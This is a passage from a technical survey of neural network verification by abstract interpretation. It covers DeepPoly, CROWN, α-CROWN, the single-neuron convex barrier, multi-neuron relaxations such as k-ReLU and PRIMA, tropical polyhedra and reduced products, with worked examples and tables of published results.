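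### Back-substitution and its proof

To find a lower bound for a new variable y, the analyser starts from the linear expression that defines y and repeatedly replaces variables by their own linear bounds:

1. Let B1 be the right-hand side of the assignment to y.
2. Given Bs = v + w1·x1 + ... + wk·xk, replace xj by Lj if wj is positive and by Uj if wj is negative. Collect terms to get Bs+1.
3. Repeat until only a constant remains. This constant is the lower bound of y.

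The upper bound uses the same steps with L and U exchanged. The procedure always ends, because each replacement introduces only variables with smaller indices.

The proof of soundness shows by induction that Bs(x) ≤ y for every point in γ(a) and every s. For s = 1 this is true because B1(x) equals y. Now suppose it is true for some s. If wj is positive, then xj ≥ Lj(x) gives wj·xj ≥ wj·Lj(x). If wj is negative, multiplying xj ≤ Uj(x) by wj reverses the inequality, which gives wj·xj ≥ wj·Uj(x). Adding these inequalities gives

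Bs+1(x) ≤ Bs(x) ≤ y.

The final constant is therefore at most y everywhere in γ(a). This also shows that the new variable satisfies the invariant, so the next ReLU transformer can rely on its numeric bounds.

In a layered network, back-substitution finds the best lower bound that γ(a) allows. Once the earlier variables have their values, xj can take any value from Lj to Uj, including the endpoint that the sign rule selects, so no replacement loosens the bound. All the imprecision therefore comes from the lines that the analyser chose at unstable ReLUs. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) contains a similar optimality result.

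### The example program in full

The table shows the complete analysis. "Same" means that the upper bound is the same expression as the lower bound.

| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x3 | x1 + x2 | same | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | same | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | same | [0, 3] |
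| x8 | x5 − x6 | same | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | same | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | same | [1, 5.5] |
| x12 | x10 | same | [0, 2] |
| x13 | x11 − x12 | same | [1, 4] |

The upper bound of x7 takes three replacements:

x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms of x3 and x4 cancel, as they did in DeepZ's analysis. If the analyser had stopped at x5 and x6 and used their intervals, it would have found an upper bound of 4 for x7. The lower bound of x7 is 0 because x5 and x6 are both at least 0. The ReLU that computes x9 is therefore stable, whereas DeepZ treated it as unstable.

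For x8 the sign rule matters. Its lower bound uses the lower bound of x5 and the upper bound of x6:

x5 − x6 ≥ 0 − (0.5·x4 + 1) = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 ≥ −2.

The intervals of x11 and x12 do not prove the property. Subtracting them gives [−1, 5.5], which again ignores that both variables depend on x10. Back-substitution from x13 cancels x10 before replacing it with any bound, and arrives at x5 + x6 + 1. This expression is at least 1, so the property holds. Its upper bound is x1 + 3, which is at most 4. The lower bound of 1 is exact, and the upper bound of 4 is 1 too high.

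The order of replacement can affect precision when a network skips layers. Suppose the program also contained y ← x9 − x7, which is always 0. Replacing x9 first gives x7 − x7, which cancels. The rule above replaces both variables at once, giving x7 − (x5 + x6). In the next round, x7 becomes x5 + x6, while the other x5 and x6 become their upper bounds, so nothing cancels and the final lower bound is −3. The analysis is still sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a tool that checks DeepPoly's transformers automatically, and its check does not depend on the order of replacement. Luna, the analyser described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), avoids this loss of precision by replacing a variable only after adding up all its uses.

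### Why each variable has only one lower bound

An unstable ReLU satisfies both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise than keeping one, and together with the upper bound they form the triangle that a zonotope cannot represent. However, keeping both is impractical because substitution multiplies the number of bounds. If x5 and x6 each had two lower bounds, their sum x7 would have four: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4.

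In general, an affine assignment with p positive and n negative coefficients would have 2^p lower bounds and 2^n upper bounds. A neuron with 200 inputs, half of them with positive weights, would have about 10^30 lower bounds, and the next layer would multiply that number again.

A linear programming solver, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, can use the whole triangle without listing these combinations, but it is much slower than back-substitution. DeepPoly instead fixes one lower line at each ReLU before processing the later assignments that determine which line is better.

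### When intervals are more precise

Let x lie between −1 and 2, and let y ← max(0, x). Since 2 > 1, the area rule chooses λ = 1, and DeepPoly stores

x ≤ y ≤ 2·(x + 1)/3, with the interval [−1, 2].

A box gives [0, 2], which is exact. DeepPoly is therefore not always more precise than interval analysis, even for a single ReLU.

Singh and colleagues point out that storing 0 as the numeric lower bound would break the invariant, even though no ReLU output is negative, because the linear bounds allow the point x = −1, y = −1, where y lies outside [0, 2]. Adding the intervals to γ(a) would restore the invariant, but back-substitution through y ≥ x would still give later variables the bound −1.

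Choosing λ = 1 does help with other statements. For z ← y − x, it gives the exact range, [0, 1], because y − x ≥ x − x = 0. With λ = 0, the lower bound would come from y − x ≥ −x ≥ −2, the same as with intervals.

Switching between the two slopes can also make the bound worse when the input region shrinks. If x lies in [−1, 0.9], the rule sets λ = 0 and y has the interval [0, 0.9]. If x lies in [−0.5, 0.9], the rule sets λ = 1 and the interval grows to [−0.5, 0.9]. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes this lack of monotonicity in CROWN, a closely related method, but proves that CROWN's bounds still converge to the true range as the input region shrinks, because they always lie inside the bounds of a looser method that is monotone.

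Researchers had found that CROWN, usually much tighter than interval analysis, gave very loose bounds on networks trained with intervals. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, traced this to the choice of lines. They proved that CROWN is never looser than interval analysis if it uses the lower bound 0 at every unstable ReLU. Both lines then stay between 0 and u, the range that interval analysis assigns, whereas the line y = x falls to l. The guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons with other lower bounds, and in the example z ← y − x, the lower bound 0 gives a looser result than y = x.

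### Fast-Lin and CROWN

Machine learning researchers developed nearly the same method without using abstract interpretation. They wanted to know the smallest distance an attacker must move an input to change its classification. Computing this distance exactly is hard, so they looked for a radius within which no attack can succeed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU by two parallel lines,

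u·x/(u − l) ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

These are the two sloping sides of DeepZ's parallelogram, so their algorithm, Fast-Lin, is exactly as precise as DeepZ. Because the slopes are equal, the lower and upper bounds of a network output have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants. Fast-Lin computes these bounds for a given radius and checks whether they prove robustness. It uses binary search to look for the largest radius at which they do.

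On networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact smallest distance, the certified radii were within a factor of two to three of it, and computing them was more than 10,000 times faster. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest distance within a factor of 0.99·ln n on every network, where n is the number of neurons and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs.

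*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which allows the two lines to have different slopes and also covers other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh. For ReLUs, CROWN chooses between λ = 0 and λ = 1 by the same area rule as DeepPoly. On an MNIST network with 4 layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified change per pixel was 0.00823 with Fast-Lin and 0.00997 with CROWN, while the average time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 7 layers of the same width, the average certified change was 26% larger with CROWN, at 0.00169 compared with 0.00134. Each average covers 100 images, with one randomly chosen wrong class per image.

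LeCates and Wu treat the CROWN and DeepPoly analyses as equivalent. There is one small difference: when u = −l, CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0. The example program happens to have such ties at x3 and x4, so they make a good test of the area rule. If x5 and x6 both have the lower slope λ, then

x7 ≥ λ·x3 + λ·x4 = 2·λ·x1 ≥ −2·λ.

With the lower slope κ for x9, back-substitution gives x13 a lower bound of 1 − 2·κ·λ.

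| Method | Slope for x5 and x6 | Slope for x9 | Lower bound of x13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| CROWN | 1 | 1 | −1 |

CROWN's choice fails to prove the property, although it has the same area at x3 and x4 as DeepPoly's. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, whose weights are not round numbers, but the example shows that the area at one ReLU is a poor guide to the bound at the output. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) makes the same point about locally optimal lines in general.

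### DeepPoly's experiments in 2019

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on the 100 images per collection used in DeepZ's experiments, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table gives the share of images for which each analyser proved the network robust when every pixel can change by up to ε.

| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
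| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
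| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

The gains are large and consistent on the fully connected networks, which were trained in the ordinary way. DeepPoly was also up to seven times as fast on these networks. On the two MNIST networks where Singh and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs, DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ did, which fits the behaviour of x9 in the example program.

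The convolutional networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, and DeepZ and DeepPoly give similar results on them until ε becomes large. A difference of one percentage point is about one image. On a smaller MNIST network, also trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly for ε up to 0.1, but at 0.12 DeepPoly proved 70% of images robust and DeepZ 53%. DeepPoly was much slower on convolutional networks because its implementation made less use of the many zero weights. On the first of these networks at ε = 0.1, it took 50 seconds per image, while DeepZ took 5.

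DeepPoly and DeepZ differed most on networks with smooth activation functions, for which DeepPoly also uses two separate lines. With ε = 0.03, DeepPoly proved 80% of the properties of a sigmoid network, and DeepZ proved 23%. For a tanh network with ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% and DeepZ proved 1%.

Singh and colleagues also gave the first proof that a network is robust to image rotations that interpolate between pixels. They took an image of a 3, let each pixel change by up to 0.001, and then allowed any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. The proof failed with a single box around all the rotated images, because the box contained too many other images. So they divided the range into 220 half-degree parts and ran DeepPoly on a separate box for each. The proof succeeded only when they also computed each box from 300 smaller angle ranges. It took about eight minutes in total.

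Researchers still compare new analysers with DeepPoly. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own SkipPoly on 32 networks. SkipPoly was equally precise on all 32 and at least as fast on half.

### Optimising the slopes

Since every λ between 0 and 1 is sound, an analyser can search for the slopes that give the best final bound. *Fastened CROWN* used gradients to search for better lines in 2019. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed the version now known as α-CROWN, in which α stands for the list of all the slopes. For fixed slopes, back-substitution gives a linear lower bound L(x, α) on the output. α-CROWN looks for

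the maximum over α of the minimum over x in X of L(x, α).

The inner minimum has a simple formula. For the outer maximum, α-CROWN uses projected gradient ascent. It moves each slope a small step in the direction that improves the bound, then sets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.

In the example program, x5 and x6 share a slope λ, which starts at CROWN's value of 1, and x9 keeps slope 1. The lower bound of x13 is then 1 − 2·λ, which starts at −1. Its derivative with respect to λ is −2, so a gradient step of size 0.1 reduces λ by 0.2. After three steps, λ is 0.4 and the bound is 0.2, which proves the property. After five steps, λ is 0 and the bound reaches its exact value of 1. A sixth step would make λ negative, which is unsound, so the projection returns it to 0.

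The bound is valid even if the search stops early or gets stuck at slopes that are not the best, because the soundness proof holds for each list of slopes, however the search found it. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) accordingly describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with no gradient steps and slopes of 0 or 1. A checker can also recompute the final bound without repeating the search. In *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, a certificate may give a looser bound than the recomputed one, but a tighter bound needs further proof.

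Only the lower lines have adjustable slopes, but these slopes can also affect an output's upper bound. LeCates and Wu explain that, under the sign rule, a variable with a negative coefficient contributes its lower line to an upper bound. The best slopes for the lower and upper bounds may differ, so their analyser optimises a separate set for each.

With fixed intervals for the ReLU inputs, the best slopes give the same bound as linear programming with the full triangle at every ReLU. Optimising the slopes can therefore recover the precision DeepPoly loses by keeping only one lower line. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than such a linear program, because changing the slopes also tightens the intervals of later ReLU inputs. A linear program has to keep its initial intervals, since treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In the example, the five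 steps raise the lower bound of x7 from −2 to 0, which makes the ReLU for x9 stable. Xu and colleagues also report that their method is ten to a hundred times as fast as solving a linear program.

α-CROWN has become the standard method of this kind. According to LeCates and Wu, it underlies the two highest-ranked tools in each of the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers.

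The remaining imprecision arises because the inputs to a layer's ReLUs fill only part of the box that bounds them. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that α-CROWN would lose no precision if the inputs could take every combination of values in the box. In that case, for any weighted sum of the ReLU outputs, some choice of slopes would give the exact minimum over the box.

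This loss is especially large when the input region is a ball, which limits the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues therefore choose lines that have to hold only on a smaller set that keeps the shape the weight matrix gives to the previous layer's values. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised the share of images with a robustness proof by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

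The same loss explains why DeepPoly's upper bound for x13 is 4 instead of 3. For every pair (x3, x4) that can occur, x5 + x6 is at most 2. At the corner (2, 2) of their box, which no input reaches, the sum is 4. The upper line for x5 has to hold at x3 = 2 for every x4, and likewise the line for x6 has to hold at x4 = 2 for every x3. No two such lines give x5 + x6 an upper bound below 3.

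## Bounding several ReLU assignments together

Adding constraints does not lower the upper bound of 3 for x5 + x6 if each constraint relates a ReLU's output only to its own input. To reach the true maximum of 2, an analyser has to use joint information about x3 and x4.

### The triangle and its linear program

For an unstable ReLU assignment y ← max(0, x), with x between l and u, the smallest convex set around the graph is the triangle

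y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

The triangle has corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its area is −l·u/2, half that of DeepZ's parallelogram. A linear programming solver can use all three sides. Ehlers proposed this relaxation in 2017.

The linear program for a whole network contains the constraints of the input region, an equation for each affine assignment and three inequalities for each unstable ReLU. For the example program, these are four inequalities for the input square, seven equations for the affine assignments and nine inequalities for x5, x6 and x10, plus the equation x9 = x7 for the stable ReLU. Minimising and maximising x13 under these constraints gives [1, 4], which is no tighter than DeepPoly's interval. The maximum occurs at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where x3 and x4 are both 1. Their triangles allow x5 = x6 = 1.5, although both ReLUs actually output 1.

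The triangles depend on l and u, so the most precise version of the method finds these bounds by solving two more linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a family of methods, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, can give bounds at best as tight as those of this most precise version. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron barrier. It holds because each method encloses the graph of a ReLU over an interval in a convex shape that contains the triangle. It also applies to α-CROWN, whatever slopes it finds.

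The barrier also applies to some methods that keep each ReLU exact. These methods drop the requirement that the values passed between statements agree, and add a penalty for any disagreement. The minimum is a valid lower bound for any choice of penalties, but Salman and colleagues prove that the best penalties give exactly the bound of the triangle linear program. Once the penalties are fixed, the problem splits into separate minimisations of a weighted sum of x and y over each ReLU's graph. Minimising over the triangle gives the same value, because a weighted sum is smallest at a corner of the triangle, and all three corners lie on the graph.

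They solved all the linear programs for a range of networks to find out how much the barrier matters, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or could misclassify after a change of at most ε per pixel. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit narrowed down its true value. The last two columns give upper bounds on the robust error from the triangle linear programs and from a fast method similar to Fast-Lin.

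| Training | ε | True robust error | Triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With linear bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first three rows, the triangle bound is at least 1.7 times the true error. The barrier matters much less for networks trained with linear bounds.

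Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest change an attack needed to succeed. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. This evidence is weaker because it covers only ten images and the attack may have missed smaller changes.

### Two ReLUs at once

The barrier exists partly because each triangle depends only on the interval of its own ReLU's input. In the example program, the triangles are therefore computed without the constraint that (x3, x4) always lies in the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2.

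Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced k-ReLU, which bounds groups of k ReLUs jointly. With k = 1, it is the triangle relaxation. For a group of two, it works as follows:

1. Find upper bounds for all sums a·x3 + b·x4 in which a and b are −1, 0 or 1, leaving out a = b = 0. These eight bounds include the two intervals and, in this example, describe the diamond exactly.
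2. Cut this shape into four pieces according to the signs of x3 and x4. Both ReLUs are affine on each piece.
3. Compute the convex hull of the four resulting pieces in the space of (x3, x4, x5, x6). The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains them.

The pieces have only five different corners: (0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0). Five corners in four dimensions form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron, which has five sides. Four of them are the familiar lower bounds x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≥ x3, x6 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4. The fifth is new:

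2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

Since 2·max(0, x) − x = |x|, the left-hand side of this constraint equals |x3| + |x4|, so the constraint is equivalent to the definition of the diamond. The upper sides of the two triangles imply only that |x3| ≤ 2 and |x4| ≤ 2, which allows the sum to reach 4.

Since x3 + x4 = 2·x1, the two kinds of constraint give

- separately: x5 + x6 ≤ 2 + x1 ≤ 3
- jointly: x5 + x6 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2.

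As x13 = x5 + x6 + 1, the joint constraint puts x13 in [1, 3], its exact range.

If (x3, x4) filled its whole box, the joint convex hull would simply combine the two triangles, and nothing would be gained.

Bounding all n ReLUs of a layer jointly would require computing the convex hull of up to 2^n pieces. Singh and colleagues therefore divide each layer into small groups, putting the ReLUs with the largest triangle relaxations together. For groups of five, they approximate the joint constraints with the constraints for all ten subsets of three. Their verifier, kPoly, first runs DeepPoly, then solves linear programs with the joint constraints wherever DeepPoly fails.

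The table gives the number of correctly classified images, among the first 1,000, for which each verifier proved robustness.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Correct | DeepPoly | kPoly | kPoly's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.015 | 950 | 259 | 506 | 464 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 0.12 | 980 | 158 | 347 | 477 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, DiffAI | 34,688 | 0.3 | 929 | 711 | 736 | 40 s |
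| CIFAR-10, residual, robustly trained | 107,496 | 8/255 | 290 | 243 | 245 | 91 s |

DeepPoly took between 0.9 and 21 seconds on these networks. Joint constraints account for only part of the improvement. On the fully connected network, for example, kPoly also treated one layer of ReLUs exactly while tightening the intervals. A comparison on the first 100 images for the smaller convolutional network isolates their effect. With triangles alone, kPoly proved 20, and with joint constraints it proved 35. Random groups gave 34, so the choice of groups hardly mattered there.

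### PRIMA: more groups, approximate hulls

A joint constraint can relate two ReLUs only if both are in the same group, so overlapping groups can capture more relations. But a layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, and computing an exact convex hull for each would take too long. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of groups and the time per group.

PRIMA divides the neurons of a layer into sets. Within each set, it chooses groups of typically three to five neurons, so that any two groups share at most a fixed number of neurons. For each group of k neurons, it bounds the same kind of sums as k-ReLU, which gives 3^k − 1 constraints, or 26 for three neurons and 242 for five.

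It then handles the ReLUs of a group one at a time instead of computing one large hull. In the example program, it could first cut the diamond at x3 = 0. On the right half, where x3 ≥ 0, adding x6 gives the constraint 2·x6 − x4 ≤ 2 − x3. On the left half, it gives 2·x6 − x4 ≤ 2 + x3. The next step adds x5, which equals x3 on the right and 0 on the left. Both constraints then take the form

2·x6 − x4 ≤ 2 + x3 − 2·x5,

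which is the joint constraint found above. Most of the work takes place in three dimensions instead of four, and larger groups save more.

The hulls are still difficult to compute. A computer can store a polyhedron as a list of corners or as a list of constraints. Convex hulls are easy to compute from corners, and intersections from constraints, but converting between the two is NP-hard in general. PRIMA approximates the hull in polynomial time. The approximation always contains the exact hull, so it is sound, and it is exact in low dimensions.

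Müller and colleagues' PRIMA could process up to a hundred times as many groups as k-ReLU. It proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified an autonomous-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. On ReLU networks, it was competitive with GPU-based methods that get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases.

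### Joint bounds for only a few neurons

Jointly bounding more groups of neurons does not always help if a solver will split the problem into cases anyway. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds for only two or three neurons, all in the same layer. They choose the neurons by estimating how much uncertainty about the output would remain if each neuron's branch were known. Solvers already use a similar test to decide where to split.

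They added this method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and compared three ways of computing the initial bounds. In all three cases, Marabou then used DeepPoly and case splitting. The comparison covered 344 robustness questions about MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours per question.

| Initial bounds | Questions solved | Average time per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
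| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The averages cover different sets of questions, so the counts are the better comparison. The selective method solved 99 more questions than DeepPoly, 65 of them on a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On dozens of easier questions, DeepPoly was faster because the tighter bounds were unnecessary. The third method is Shmuel and Katz's own implementation, so we cannot infer from its poor result how PRIMA would have done.

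### One ReLU with all its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier without grouping neurons. It relates a ReLU's output to all the variables in the weighted sum before it, and not only to the sum. In the example program, x5 = max(0, x1 + x2) satisfies

x5 ≤ 1 + x2,

because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. In the same way, x6 = max(0, x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two gives x5 + x6 ≤ 2, so this method also finds the exact range of x13. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on such inequalities surpassed the best possible method limited by the barrier.

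### Tropical polyhedra

All the shapes so far are convex, so they cannot represent an unstable ReLU exactly. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (Goubault, Palumby and colleagues, 2021) uses tropical polyhedra, which can. A tropical polyhedron is defined like an ordinary one, but with maximum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication. Max(0, x) is then linear, and its transformer is exact. Affine assignments become the difficult part, because they are generally not linear in this algebra.

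One example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and computes y1 = max(0, x1 − x2 − 1). The possible pairs (x1, y1) form a line segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), attached to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). This set is not convex, but it is a tropical polyhedron. It implies that y1 is at most 0.25 when x1 is between −0.25 and 0.25. The smallest convex set containing the pairs allows y1 to reach 0.625 in that range, so it is too loose to prove that y1 stays below 0.5.

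This advantage is smaller than it looks, because even intervals give y1 ≤ 0.25 if one restricts x1 to [−0.25, 0.25] before the analysis. The tropical domain helps when a single analysis has to provide bounds for many parts of the input region.

On the example program, tropical polyhedra lose precision before the first ReLU. A tropical polyhedron that contains two points also contains their coordinatewise maximum. Any tropical polyhedron around the diamond contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), and therefore (2, 2), so x5 + x6 seems to reach 4, as with boxes. Goubault and colleagues reduce such losses by dividing the input region. In their example, the shape for the two outputs has 2.5 times the exact area before subdivision, 1.5 times after one subdivision and 1.25 times after another.

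### Which functions have an exactly analysable network

Baader and colleagues, whose interval results appear above, also ask which functions have a ReLU network that a tighter relaxation analyses exactly. The analysis is exact if the bounds for that one network equal the true range on every input box. The table gives their results for piecewise linear functions, and "open" marks questions they left unanswered. The entry for joint bounds on max(x, y) follows from the work of Mao, Zhang and Vechev described below.

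| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | not all | not all | no |
| DeepPoly with one fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Joint bounds for a whole layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value shows why the second column differs. Interval analysis is inexact for every network that computes this function, but DeepPoly analyses max(0, x) + max(0, −x) exactly if it uses lower slope 0 at every ReLU. On [−1, 1], the two upper lines add up to (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, and the lower bound is 0.

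The network −x + 2·max(0, x) computes the same function, but with slope 0 its lower bound on [−1, 1] is −1. The triangle includes both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, so −x + 2·y is at least −x and at least x, which gives a lower bound of 0. In general, for a convex function with several bends, DeepPoly with slope 0 analyses one network of this simple form exactly. With triangles, the ReLU at each bend can face either direction, so the number of networks that can be analysed exactly grows exponentially with the number of bends.

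The proof for triangles uses the fact that the convex hull of a convex function's graph over an interval is the region between the graph and the chord joining its ends. The chord of a sum of functions is the sum of their chords, so adding the triangles of convex pieces gives the exact hull of the whole function's graph.

With two inputs, this fails even for max(x, y), whose range on a box is trivial to find by evaluating two corners. Baader and colleagues prove by contradiction that no finite network for it has an exact triangle analysis:

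1. A finite network bends along finitely many lines. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. In that neighbourhood, one can replace the network by a linear function plus α·max(0, x − y) without making the triangle analysis less precise.
3. The only such network that computes the maximum is y + max(0, x − y). After rescaling the neighbourhood to contain [0, 1]², its triangle upper bound on that square is 1.5, reached at x = y = 1, but the true maximum is 1.

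The theorem rules out exact analysis on every box, but not close approximation, which the interval theorems guarantee.

### The limits of joint bounds

Joint bounds give the exact output range of this network for max(x, y). Its output is a weighted sum of y and one ReLU output, and a weighted sum has the same range over a set as over its convex hull. The same argument applies to every network with one hidden layer, and such networks can represent all piecewise linear functions of one variable.

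Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this does not extend to deeper networks. The most precise relaxation that handles one layer at a time computes the convex hull of the whole layer. For every input polytope with more than one point and every number T, there is a network for which even this relaxation gives a lower bound at least T too low. They formalised all their proofs in Lean.

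For an input x between −1 and 1, their construction starts with the layer

v1 = max(0, x + 1), v2 = max(0, x).

As x increases, (v1, v2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The convex hull of this bent path includes (1, 0.5), which the network never reaches. The remaining layers compute

2T·|v1 − 1| + 2T·|v2 − 0.5|,

which is 0 at (1, 0.5) but at least T everywhere on the path. Later constraints cannot remove the false point because each one has to hold for every point that the previous layer's shape allows.

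Handling several layers jointly doesn't remove the limit either. If a relaxation jointly handles groups containing any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, one can insert enough identity layers between the two parts of the network that no group includes both. Handling all the layers jointly would be exact, but it amounts to solving the original problem.

The theorem also explains why joint bounds are exact on the example program. The possible pairs (x5, x6) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the pairs (x9, x10) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The set is convex after every layer, so taking its convex hull adds no false points.

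Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any network and one fixed input polytope, there is a network with the same outputs on that polytope whose joint analysis is exact. The proof adds layers that clamp the output between its true minimum m and true maximum n. Building these layers requires already knowing m and n, which the analysis is supposed to find.

They contrast this with the impossibility result for triangles, but Baader and colleagues require a single network that works on every box, while the positive theorem for general networks concerns one fixed box. On a fixed box, clipping the output gives exact bounds even with intervals. For example, intervals give [0, 2] for h = y + max(0, x − y) on [0, 1]². The network 1 − max(0, 1 − h) has the same outputs on this square, and intervals give its exact range, [0, 1]. Joint bounds have an advantage for max(x, y) that holds on every box,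 but the positive theorem does not establish a similar advantage for general networks.

Joint bounds can also reduce the number of cases an analyser must split a problem into. For the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, computed by taking the maximum of two at a time, a method that splits until every ReLU is stable needs 2^(d−1) cases (524,288 for d = 20), while the joint analysis needs only one.

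## Combining domains and splitting into cases

When one abstract domain fails to prove a true property, an analyser can run two domains together, so that each recovers some of the precision the other loses. It can also divide the problem into cases and analyse each case separately. Both approaches work with any of the domains described so far.

### Reduced products

The simplest way to combine two domains is to run both analyses independently and intersect their final results. Each result contains every value that can occur, so the intersection does too. In a reduced product, the two analyses exchange information while they run. *A Survey on Product Operators in Abstract Interpretation* (Cortesi, Costantini and Ferrara, 2013) describes both kinds of combination for programs in general. *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban,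 2021) applies reduced products to networks.

In this version, the domains exchange intervals. If one domain bounds a variable by [a1, b1] and the other by [a2, b2], both continue with [max(a1, a2), min(b1, b2)].

Urban demonstrates this on the six-input aircraft network, where the difference between the two outputs must be positive. The table also includes the result of intersecting the final intervals.

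| Analysis | Bounds on the output difference | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | [−6171.35, 5000] | no |
| Symbolic propagation | [−6171.35, 5000] | no |
| DeepPoly | [−1424.80, 9072.12] | no |
| Symbolic propagation and DeepPoly, intersected at the end | [−1424.80, 5000] | no |
| Reduced product of symbolic propagation and DeepPoly | [670.04, 5000] | yes |

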